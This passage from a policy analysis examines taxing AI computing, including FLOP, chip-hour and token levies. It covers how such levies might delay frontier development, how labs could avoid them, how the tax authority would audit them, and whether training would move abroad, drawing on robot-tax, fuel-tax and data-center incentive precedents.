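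A tax also gives labs another reason to look for efficient algorithms. A method that halves the arithmetic in the earlier training run saves $16.5 million of its $33 million rental bill. With a FLOP tax of $24 million on the run, the same method saves $28.5 million. The lab keeps the method if the government later lifts the tax, which contributes to overhang, the fast progress that can follow when a restraint ends.

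Researchers need computing to find better algorithms, though, so a levy might slow that work too. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing that went into each innovation. Many took very little computing. The experiments for the Transformer, the 2017 design that most language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips. At the earlier rate of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, its inventors would have owed $40. Nine innovations used a negligible number of FLOP, although some of those needed many chips for brief tests.

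Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit on computing, either the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 chips. A tax that doubles the price of computing is far milder than either limit, so it would probably have prevented few of these innovations.

But past innovations may have been easier to find than future ones. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, about 4 percent of the earlier training run. Barnett also counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method succeeds at a larger scale. The catalogue covers only the main stage of training, not the later stages in which models learn to reason or write code.

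Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the bottleneck in algorithmic progress. They measure AI capability by the "time horizon", the human working time required for software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because algorithms improve more slowly too.

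A constant levy would not change the growth rate in this model either. But under a 100 percent levy, the lab would always be running experiments it could have run six months earlier without the levy, so its algorithms would eventually fall six months behind too. The delay would then be the full 6 months rather than 3.3.

If n is 1, the two assumptions give a delay of 3.3 to 6 months for a 100 percent levy and 0.9 to 1.6 months for a 20 percent levy. The true delay probably lies in between, because better algorithms depend on both experiments and people's ideas. Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of language models and found that the time horizon rose with training computing roughly as they expected. That supports the link between computing and capability, but it does not test whether experiments are the main limit on better algorithms. They estimate that algorithms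 improve about 3.5-fold a year, close to the figure Barnett cites.

In the model, a lasting slowdown matters much more than a single setback. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its computing will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model forecasts that AI agents will reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. These forecasts assume that AI systems can't speed up the improvement of algorithms without more computing. If they can, slower growth in computing would cause less delay.

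### Computing prices and spending on safety

A levy might also change how carefully labs work. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, each lab divides its computing between performance and safety. Safety improves with the computing a lab spends on it, but gets harder to achieve as performance rises. Three numbers determine what happens when computing becomes more expensive:

- α is the percentage improvement in safety from 1 percent more safety computing.
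- β is the percentage improvement in performance from 1 percent more performance computing.
- θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent.

If a lab cuts both kinds of computing by 1 percent, it loses α percent of its safety directly but regains θ × β percent because its model is less powerful. A higher price therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ × β is greater than α, or

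θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Now suppose a tax leads the lab to halve both kinds of computing. If θ is 2, the odds improve by a factor of 1.41 and the probability rises to 85 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds drop to 0.84 times their original value and the probability falls to 77 percent.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and found that this rule held in each, but they did not prove it mathematically. Nobody knows the value of θ, and it may differ from one danger to another. Making a self-driving car safer may also make it perform better, so θ could be low or even negative in that case. People who want to slow frontier AI usually believe that more capable models are much harder to control. If so, θ is high and a levy would help.

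The model also measures only the effect of how much computing a lab uses, not of time. In Gan's model, slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, so a delay can be worthwhile even if they get no additional computing.

A government could try to get both benefits by exempting safety research from the levy. Labs would then have a reason to label as much of their work as possible "safety research". Gan points out that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart, and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

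## Is computing harder to hide from a tax than robots are?

A lab could label ordinary research "safety research" to escape a levy, just as critics expect factories to relabel their machines to escape a robot tax. The delays calculated so far apply only if labs pay the levy on all their computing. If a lab can lawfully keep three quarters of its computing outside a 20 percent levy, its computing costs rise by only 5 percent on average, and the levy delays development much less.

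### How firms could avoid a robot tax

*Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?* (Bogenschneider, 2020) describes how the difficulty of defining a robot led to a series of articles about whether the tax should apply to dishwashers. Software is even harder to define, because a seller can build it into something else. Suppose a company pays $100,000 for a program that replaces its invoice clerks, and a 10 percent robot tax applies. The seller could instead include the program in an accounting package and raise the package's price by $100,000. The company would then automate the same work and owe no robot tax.

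Bogenschneider thinks critics exaggerate the problem, because American businesses already classify their machines for tax purposes. A restaurant, unlike a family, can deduct the cost of a dishwasher. Owners report how they use the machine, and the Internal Revenue Service may check during an audit. This shows that a tax authority could run a robot tax, but not that it could run one well. Bogenschneider also mentions the rules for hobby farms and home offices, which are complicated even though they involve much less money than a car factory would.

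A government can tax the profits from robots without counting the machines, but multinational companies can move profits by choosing the prices that their subsidiaries charge each other. Suppose a Korean subsidiary earns $100 million from an automated factory and pays $80 million to a sister company in a tax haven to use a patent. Korea can then tax only $20 million. The patent payment would not reduce a fixed tax on each robot, but Korea would have to decide which machines are robots.

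Bogenschneider rates how easily firms could avoid 11 kinds of robot tax. A tax on layoffs gets a "low" rating, although Kovacev expected such a tax to be hard to apply. Pigouvian taxes, which charge for harm to others, get a "high" rating. These ratings are one author's preliminary opinions, but the "high" rating matters here because a levy meant to slow AI is a Pigouvian tax. Governments can rarely observe the harm, so they have to tax a measurable proxy. Robots have no obvious unit to tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

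### Countable chips and few owners

Chips are much easier to count than robots. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Even a chip that Google designs for its own use has to be made in a factory. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues write in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that developers can estimate before a training run starts how much computing it will take, and that others can verify the amount afterward.

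Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Its share is equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and chips Google designed provide almost 4 million of that. Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue.

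The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five frontier labs used at the end of 2025:

| Lab | Computing, in H100 equivalents | Likely range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
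| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The total is about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's AI computing, the five labs use about 30 percent of it.

The ranges are wide because Epoch AI has to work from company statements, financial reports and estimates of electricity use. A tax authority could demand invoices and inventories instead. OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of the five labs' computing and rent nearly all their chips, so their suppliers also have records of what they rented out and what they charged. For most of the other half, only the lab's parent company has records.

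A tax on large training runs would also have few payers, at least at first. Epoch AI's list, which stops around the middle of 2025, includes 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Twelve developers made those 33 models, and another 22 models might have exceeded the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

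The number of payers depends heavily on the threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* cites a count of at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, with 126 more possible. A government that wants to tax only the frontier has to keep raising the threshold as computing grows.

### Taxes on fuel and cigarettes

Governments already collect some of their most reliable taxes from a small number of companies. The United States collects its gasoline tax when fuel leaves a storage terminal, so it doesn't have to audit every gas station or driver. It collects its cigarette tax from manufacturers and importers. Bogenschneider notes that critics of robot taxes say cigarettes, alcohol and fossil fuels are better things to tax.

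A government could collect a chip levy in the same way, from importers or companies that buy chips in bulk. Smaller buyers would then pay through higher prices, without filing a return.

Fuel taxes also show how difficult it is to tax only some uses of a product. American farmers can buy diesel for their tractors without paying the highway tax. To stop truckers from using this untaxed diesel, the law requires sellers to dye it red, and inspectors can check trucks' tanks for the dye. A chip carries no such mark, and the same chip can switch from training a model to answering customers' questions within hours.

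### Do few payers mean more lobbying?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups lobby more effectively than large ones because each member has more to gain. Suppose a tax costs five companies $1.2 billion a year each, and a $20 million campaign would raise the chance of an exemption by 5 percentage points. The campaign would be worth $60 million to each company in the first year alone, so any one of them would gain even if it paid the whole bill. If 10,000 companies split the same $6 billion tax equally, the campaign would be worth only $30,000 to each, and none would pay for it alone.

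Large data-center operators already have exemptions that are consistent with this argument. Virginia taxes their electricity but not their chips, and the American chip tariff exempts domestic data centers. Faivre and Cen also list political capture among the dangers of taxing AI. But legislators may have granted these exemptions to attract investment, with or without lobbying.

Europe's experience gives less support. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepted computing as a rough measure for now but called for an alternative test based on what a model can do. The final guidelines kept computing as the main measure and said only that the European Commission might consider benchmarks later.

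The Commission raised one threshold after consulting the public. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the draft treated models above 10²² FLOP as general-purpose AI. The final version uses 10²³, which spares small developers but makes no difference to frontier labs.

Spreading a tax over many companies does not guarantee its survival either. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax that thousands of firms would have paid. Fuel and cigarette taxes have lasted for decades even though few companies pay them. But the American federal gasoline tax has stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has cut its value by more than half. A compute tax could survive but weaken in the same way, which would be a problem if it were meant to slow growth, because such a tax has to keep rising.

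Companies can also get help from their own governments. When European countries taxed digital services, most of the cost fell on a few American companies, and the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues expect the same response to a token tax and suggest that countries adopt it together, since a group would be harder to pressure.

### One chip, several jobs

A tax authority can count chips without knowing what they are used for. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If a tax covered only R&D, OpenAI would have a reason to report R&D computing as inference wherever it could.

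Some computing is hard to classify even for an honest lab, because a model that writes training material is doing inference as part of R&D. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, learned from games it played against itself. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, reports that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from the move took about 10¹¹. A tax that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99.8 percent of the computing.

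A commercial lab could also train a new model on answers it gave to paying customers, and argue that the computing that produced them was inference because customers paid for it. A tax on R&D would need a rule for such cases. Taxing every saved answer would burden ordinary customer service, but exempting them all would let the lab produce training data untaxed.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that record how much power chips use and how much data they exchange. The meters can't show what the chips are calculating, but conventional training involves constant communication among thousands of chips, so the records might reveal a large training run. They would be less useful for detecting a model that is writing its own training data, because that looks much like a model answering customers' questions.

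### How the European Union counts training

The most detailed official rules for counting FLOP are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They help developers determine whether a model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold, and a FLOP tax could borrow them:

| Use of computing | Counts toward the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Steps that change the model's parameters | Yes |
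| Writing private training data, including data the lab discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the lab combines into this one | Yes |
| Writing training data that is publicly available | No |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | No |
| Training a larger model from which this one learns (distillation) | No |
| Training separate models that score this one's answers | No |
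| Tests of the finished model | No |

The exclusions are reasonable for a rule that sorts models by their likely capability. But a tax meant to slow development would, with the same exclusions, miss much of the experimental work that used most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024.

Erben and colleagues, who advised the Commission, propose a different rule. They would count computing if it changes the model's parameters directly or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The computing used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games would count, because the moves were suited to the program as it was at the time. Computing used to produce material that could train other models just as well would not.

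Suppose a lab uses 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 1.2 × 10²⁵ to write private training text that could also train other models. The Commission would count 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would count only 2.4 × 10²⁵. At a tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the difference is $12 million. Under the Commission's rule, the lab could save that by publishing the text, but its competitors could then use it too.

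Erben and colleagues warn that any definition will encourage developers to design training methods around it. They recommend raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they think the lower figure captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year.

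### How accurately can anyone measure FLOP?

The Commission allows developers to choose between two methods. One uses the design of the model, as in the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token. The other uses the hardware:

FLOP = chips × seconds × top speed per chip × share of top speed achieved

In the earlier example, 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for about 3 million seconds at 40 percent of that speed, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the lab reported 30 percent instead of 40, the total would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the tax would fall from $24 million to $18 million.

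Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to use both methods and report the geometric mean of the results (the square root of their product). If one method gave 2.4 × 10²⁵ and the other 3.36 × 10²⁵, the official figure would be 2.84 × 10²⁵.

Errors of this size matter much more for a tax than for a threshold, because most models are far above or below the threshold. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure. A lab that used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 1.85 × 10²⁵, stay within that margin, and cut its tax by about $5.5 million. The guidelines require an honest estimate, but an auditor would struggle to prove that the lab had deliberately chosen a low one.

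A government could also check a lab's report against the model's performance. Epoch AI estimates training computing from test scores when developers don't disclose it, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold. An auditor could use the method to choose which labs to investigate, but it isn't accurate enough to calculate how much tax they owe.

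Chip-hours, adjusted for each chip's top speed, would be easier to tax. Cloud companies already bill by the hour, and nobody would have to estimate what share of the top speed a lab achieved. The earlier run takes about 17 million chip-hours, so a charge of $1.43 an hour would raise the same $24 million. A lab could still reduce its tax by using its chips more efficiently, but not by underreporting its efficiency.

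### Ways to shrink the tax

AI chips can often do twice as many operations per second if they use shorter, less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. If shorter numbers halve the chip time in the earlier run, the rental bill falls from $33 million to $16.5 million, but the FLOP tax stays at $24 million. If the law counted each shorter operation as half an operation, the tax would fall to $12 million.

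A lab might also switch to integer operations, which a literal reading of "FLOP" (floating-point operations) excludes. A 2023 US executive order and a 2024 California bill closed this gap by covering "integer or floating-point operations", as Pistillo and colleagues describe. The order is no longer in force, and California's governor vetoed the bill.

Adjusting chip-hours for speed raises similar questions. Epoch AI compares chips by their top speed with 8-bit numbers, but notes that memory and connections between chips also matter, so two chips with the same rating may do different amounts of useful work. Manufacturers can also design chips around a legal definition. In 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both high computing speed and fast connections. Nvidia then began selling the A800 in China, which matched an existing chip's computing speed but had slower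 connections.

Suppose a lab owes nothing on a run of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, but owes $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP on the entire run if it exceeds that threshold. A lab that goes 1 percent over owes $10.1 million, so it has a strong reason to stop just short. If the tax covers only the excess, the lab owes $100,000 and has little reason to change its plans. Taxing only the excess is therefore safer, although it raises less from each run.

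**Related companies.** A lab could divide its 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP among three subsidiaries, each using 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train part of a model. If the threshold applied to each company separately, the group would owe nothing instead of $14 million. The obvious remedy is to treat companies with the same owner as one taxpayer and add up all the computing used to make a model, as the Commission does when a developer combines several models into one.

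When a company like Google runs its AI lab on its own data centers, a tax on the price of computing gives it a reason to set a low internal price for the chips the lab uses. A charge per chip-hour removes this advantage because it doesn't depend on that price. It doesn't solve the problem of distinguishing training from other uses, because the company would still be the one reporting which hours went to training.

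A developer can take an existing model with public parameters and train it further. Under the European guidelines, the developer generally becomes responsible for a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). If a tax followed that rule, a company could add 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training to the model in the earlier example without paying the $8 million in tax it would otherwise owe.

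Even a small amount of further training can improve a model's performance. Erben and colleagues cite research in which a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after further training that used about 2 percent as much computing as the original training. A tax on FLOP would barely affect such gains.

Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a lab uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model for internal use, then trains a cheaper model on its answers and sells that one. A tax on each model sold would miss the larger run and forgo $100 million. To prevent this, the tax would have to apply when the lab does the computing, whether or not it releases the model.

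### Auditing tokens

A token tax avoids these questions about training, but token counts are hard to check because only the AI company can see everything its model does to produce an answer. A company that charges by the token has a reason to overstate the count to its customers and understate it to the tax authority.

Irwin and colleagues propose an audit in three stages. The cloud company that runs the model would first check the reported tokens against its own records without looking inside the model. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on the average number of tokens for that kind of model. Norway has similarly taxed oil companies on a standard price instead of the one they report. As a last resort, the AI company would have to show independent auditors how its model produced the text.

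The first two stages don't work yet. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an outsider who sees only the answer can't tell how long the reasoning was. A company could also run a cheaper model than it claims, or split the text into fewer tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest hidden marks in the text and secure areas on chips as possible solutions, but acknowledge that for now a government would need the third stage. AI companies are likely to resist that stage because it could expose trade secrets.

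Suppose the tax is charged on a standard 500 tokens per answer, but a model uses 5,000 because it reasons at length. At $1 per million tokens and a 10 percent tax, the company should owe $500,000 on a billion answers, but the standard charge is $50,000. The company pays nothing more if the model reasons for longer, so the tax does not discourage computing beyond the standard amount.

The plan depends on cloud companies keeping independent records. When Google runs its own model on its own chips, the same company produces the tokens and checks the count. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to such a company, but the government would have no independent records to compare with the company's own.

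A business can avoid the audit by running a publicly available model on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such users. A government with a complete register could tax the chips directly.

### Which tax base is hardest to avoid?

Chips are the hardest tax base to hide, because they come from few factories and most go to a few large buyers. But the five labs use only about 30 percent of the world's AI computing. If the other four divide their computing among uses as OpenAI does, about 15 percent of the world's total goes to frontier R&D, so about $85 of every $100 collected by a worldwide levy would come from other uses. The R&D share may grow, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled.

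Electricity is just as easy to measure, but an electricity tax also covers computing that has nothing to do with AI, and it collects less per unit of computing as chips become more efficient. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing quadrupled, so the tax on each unit of its computing would have fallen by about a quarter.

R&D compute is the tax base that best matches the aim of slowing development. It is also the easiest to relabel, because the labs know best which work serves customers and which improves models. Tax authorities would need access to detailed usage records, which would be least reliable where a lab owns its data centers.

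The FLOP used in large training runs are easier to identify than R&D as a whole, but labs could avoid the tax by shifting to smaller runs or doing more work on existing models. The tax would have the most effect if large runs remained necessary for progress.

A tax on tokens is poorly suited to slowing development. It is hard to audit, and even a perfect audit would measure what customers use rather than what labs spend on new models.

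A government could combine the strengths of these tax bases by taxing every advanced chip and refunding the tax on uses it doesn't want to discourage. The United States already does something similar for farmers who buy taxed gasoline for their tractors. A hospital or weather service would claim its money back, while a lab would have to prove that its chips had served customers to get a refund, which would give it a reason to keep good records. But most of the tax would be refundable, so the government would have to process many claims, and it would still be hard to detect a lab falsely claiming that training was inference.

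## Would a levy move frontier training abroad?

A lab that can't hide its chips from a tax authority can still put them in another country. Critics of compute levies often make two claims together. One is that labs would move their training, so an American lab would train its next model in Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia. The other is that untaxed rivals would gain, because an American lab that stayed home would train less while a Chinese lab caught up. ITIF combines the two when it argues that a compute tax would send investment and innovation elsewhere, weaken American leadership and do little to slow AI worldwide.

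Both claims also appear in the robot-tax debate. If a robot tax adds $300 to the cost of every car a Korean company makes, the company could build its next factory in Vietnam, the kind of move Kovacev and Summers predicted. Or it could stay in Korea and lose customers to a Japanese carmaker, in which case Korea would make fewer cars even though no robots moved abroad.

If an American lab moves its training abroad to avoid the levy, the training continues at almost full speed and the levy fails to slow AI development. If the lab stays, the levy does slow it, but a foreign lab may build an equally dangerous model soon afterward. How soon depends on how far behind the foreign lab is and how much it learns from the American one. Congress could address relocation by taxing American labs wherever they train, but that would not affect a Chinese company.

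### Why training could move more easily than a factory

A lab has to move a finished model only once, over a network, while a carmaker has to ship every car to a buyer. At two bytes per parameter, the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is a 400-gigabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send anywhere in under six minutes.

Training also doesn't need to happen near customers. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) explains in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that remote areas could compete for AI training even though they can't attract most other data centers. Banks and video services want their data centers close by because distance delays every response, but an extra fraction of a second doesn't matter for a training run that takes five weeks.

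Few people have to move with the chips. According to JLARC, a typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, or one per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers. The researchers who design the model can stay in San Francisco and use the chips remotely.

A new site doesn't need local suppliers. Equipment makes up 68 percent of what companies invest in Virginia's data centers, and most of it comes from outside the state, so the same servers could go to another country. Companies also replace their equipment about every five years, so a lab can put its next generation of chips abroad without abandoning working ones.

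### What holds training in place

The main obstacle to moving is electricity. JLARC reports that the largest new data centers draw 100 to more than 200 megawatts each, and that some planned campuses will need well over 1,000, more than Virginia's largest nuclear reactor produces. A single building takes 12 to 18 months to build, and a full campus can take five years or more. Few places combine that much spare power with large flat sites and nearby high-voltage lines.

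But a shortage of power at home is also a reason to leave. JLARC forecasts that Virginia's electricity demand would double within ten years if unconstrained, and expects the state to struggle to supply even half of that growth. ITIF reports that AI companies are already looking abroad because American officials are resisting new data centers. It names Brazil and Mexico as the newest destinations and notes that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub.

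The Emirates have the most ambitious plans. In May 2025, the Emirati company G42 and its American partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, including one gigawatt for OpenAI. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as in the earlier example, one gigawatt could run about 700,000 chips, 35 times as many as the training run in that example used. The project shows that large-scale training could move to the Gulf, but since no compute levy prompted it, it isn't evidence that a tax would cause such a move.

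Nvidia can't ship its most advanced chips to the Gulf without an American export license. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, a small part of what the planned sites could hold. The American government can therefore limit how much training moves there, and could refuse a license for a project meant to avoid an American levy. Industrial robot makers are spread across Japan, Europe and China, so no single government has this power over a company that wants to move its factory abroad.

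Labs also have to protect their models from theft. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, American AI companies are far from able to keep out attackers backed by a foreign state. Training abroad adds to the danger because the host government controls the territory where the servers are. Staff also help keep a lab in place. They don't need to work near the chips, but many would have to move if the company itself left the country.

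### How data centers respond to state taxes

The best available evidence on how taxes affect where data centers are built comes from American states, which have competed for them through tax law for almost 20 years. News From The States reports that 38 states now offer tax incentives specifically for data centers. According to the Tax Foundation, states rarely tax the hardware in practice, and California is the most notable exception.

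JLARC found that the only major American data-center markets in states with such a tax are those in California and northern New Jersey. Both are small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. Taxes may be one reason, but electricity and land are also expensive there.

A typical data center in Virginia costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, and the sales-tax exemption initially saves its owner $9 million to $15.5 million, or roughly 4 to 5 percent. Company representatives, who have an obvious interest in keeping the exemption, told JLARC that it was a key consideration. They all said that letting it expire in 2035 would make it harder for Virginia to attract new data centers and keep existing ones.

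Two official estimates of the effect differ widely. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) attributed up to 90 percent of the activity at exempt data centers to the exemption. The auditors calculated that the tax savings equaled 21 percent of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years, then used a general scale to estimate the effect of an incentive that size. They did not observe what companies did without the exemption, and they warned that the scale omits other reasons for choosing a site.

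Georgia's first evaluation of its own exemption, in 2022, reused the 90 percent estimate. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025) instead used state records on 34 data centers and information on sites in all 50 states. Its statistical model, which accounts for competing exemptions in neighboring states, attributed only 30 percent of construction to Georgia's exemption and found that the other 70 percent would have happened anyway.

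The newer estimate is more credible because it uses data on actual data centers, but it still implies a strong response to taxes. State and local sales taxes in Georgia total about 7 percent, so if charging them reduced construction by 30 percent, the elasticity would be about −4. The older estimate would imply −13.

Opponents of the exemptions also argue that much of the construction would happen without them, a possibility Brookings raises in its review of data centers' effects on employment. *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that more than a dozen states are cutting back or rewriting their exemptions. Minnesota has already ended its exemption for electricity, according to the University of Georgia. If construction holds up in these states, the case that taxes drive data centers away will weaken.

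The best-known studies by critics focus more on what the subsidies cost than on whether they affect where companies build. LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, warn in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* that data centers are endangering state budgets. AutoInformed reports from Tarczynska's 2026 update that Georgia raised its estimate of the exemption's cost for one fiscal year by 664 percent, to $2.5 billion. A cost that high shows that many companies claim the exemption, but not how many would have built elsewhere without it.

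### Why countries are different from states

A company that chooses Tennessee over Georgia keeps the same currency, courts, federal taxes and export rules, and it can usually serve the same customers. It also has dozens of states to choose from. If it leaves the United States, all of those change, and far fewer places can supply enough power and obtain enough chips. A federal levy would apply in every state, so moving to another state would not avoid it. A federal levy would therefore probably send less computing abroad than a state tax of the same size sends to other states.

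A levy may be more likely to move frontier training than state taxes were to move the data centers in these studies. Most of those data centers serve customers who need quick responses, while training can happen almost anywhere. The state taxes are also only a few percent of the cost of equipment. A levy large enough to slow frontier labs by several months would give them a much stronger reason to overcome the obstacles to moving, and no study has tested a tax of that size.

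Companies' choice of site also depends on how long they expect the levy to last. JLARC found that they usually compare the costs of sites over 15 to 20 years. A tax that expires after two years, like the one on electricity in Virginia, should affect their choice much less than a permanent one.

### When would a lab leave?

A lab planning a new site has to weigh the levy against the extra cost and delay of building abroad. No published estimate covers all three, so the figures here are invented to show the method.

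The lab expects to use $1 billion worth of computing a year for five years. Staff and data cost another $250 million a year, wherever the chips are. A 20 percent levy on computing would add $200 million a year, raising the total cost of training by 16 percent. Abroad, the lab would pay no levy, but security and transport would make computing 5 percent more expensive. The foreign site would also open six months later, and each month of delay would cost the lab $100 million in profit.

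cost of moving = 5 × $50 million + 6 × $100 million = $850 million

break-even levy = $850 million/$5 billion = 17%

At 20 percent, the lab would owe $1 billion over the five years, so it would save $150 million by moving. At 10 percent, it would stay. The result depends mostly on the delay:

| Opening date abroad compared with home | Cost of moving | Levy at which the lab leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months later | $1.45 billion | 29% |
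| 6 months later | $850 million | 17% |
| Same date | $250 million | 5% |
| 6 months earlier | −$350 million | Leaves without a levy |

The first lab to move might face a long delay, but later ones could rent space at existing sites. Each large data center built in the Gulf therefore lowers the levy that American labs would tolerate before moving. If connecting to the grid takes longer at home than abroad, a lab may leave for that reason alone.

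The possibility of leaving also limits how long a levy can delay a lab. If computing doubles every six months and its elasticity of demand is −1, a lab that stays and pays 17 percent more for computing is about 1.4 months behind where it would have been without the levy. At any higher rate, it leaves. It then loses six months on the new site, but once it has foreign sites running on schedule, it pays only 5 percent more than before the levy and is less than two weeks behind. A 100 percent levy would delay a lab by six months if it had to stay, but because it can leave, the long-run delay would be little more than under a 5 percent levy.

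### Three ways to write the law

These results apply to a levy on computing within a country's borders. Faivre and Cen warn that companies might shop for the jurisdiction with the lowest taxes on electricity or water and do their computing there. Ramzanali sorts possible AI taxes by who pays, and that choice affects which labs can escape:

| What the United States taxes | American lab training at home | American lab training abroad | Chinese lab using Chinese chips |
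|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers on American soil | Pays | Escapes | Escapes |
| American developers, wherever they train | Pays | Pays | Escapes |
| Chips from American designers, wherever they go | Pays | Pays | Escapes |
| Access to models in the American market | Pays | Pays | Pays only if it sells there |

A levy based on the data center's location is the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can visit the site. It would work best at a low rate, or if export licenses kept chips from leaving the country.

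A levy could apply to American developers wherever they train their models. The United States already taxes some of the foreign profits of American companies, so taxing their foreign computing would extend an existing principle. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, it would owe the same amount per FLOP as in Texas. To avoid the levy, it would have to stop being an American company. Some companies used to do this on paper by merging with a smaller foreign firm and adopting its address, until Congress restricted the practice in 2004. A levy could also count a lab as American if most of its researchers work in the United States. But auditors would need records from foreign data centers, and founders could set up new labs abroad from the start.

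A levy on American companies' worldwide chip sales would raise the cost of training in Abu Dhabi as much as in Virginia, because those companies design most of the advanced chips that labs use. But the US Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and courts might have to decide whether that ban covers the many chips that are made in Taiwan and could ship straight to foreign buyers. The levy would also give foreign customers more reason to buy from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

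A charge for access to the American market would depend on where a model's users are. Suppose any company that sells a model to Americans owes $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP used to train it. The tax on the earlier training run would be $24 million, whether it took place in Virginia, Abu Dhabi or Beijing. A government could hardly tax robots this way, because customs officers would need to know how many robots had worked on each imported car. The AI charge would cover few models, but verifying how much compute a foreign lab used in training would be difficult. A lab could also avoid the charge by using its best model only internally or selling it only in other countries.

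American export law has a precedent for rules that depend on the user's nationality instead of the chips' location. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in October 2023, suppliers need an American license to provide advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a data center in another country.

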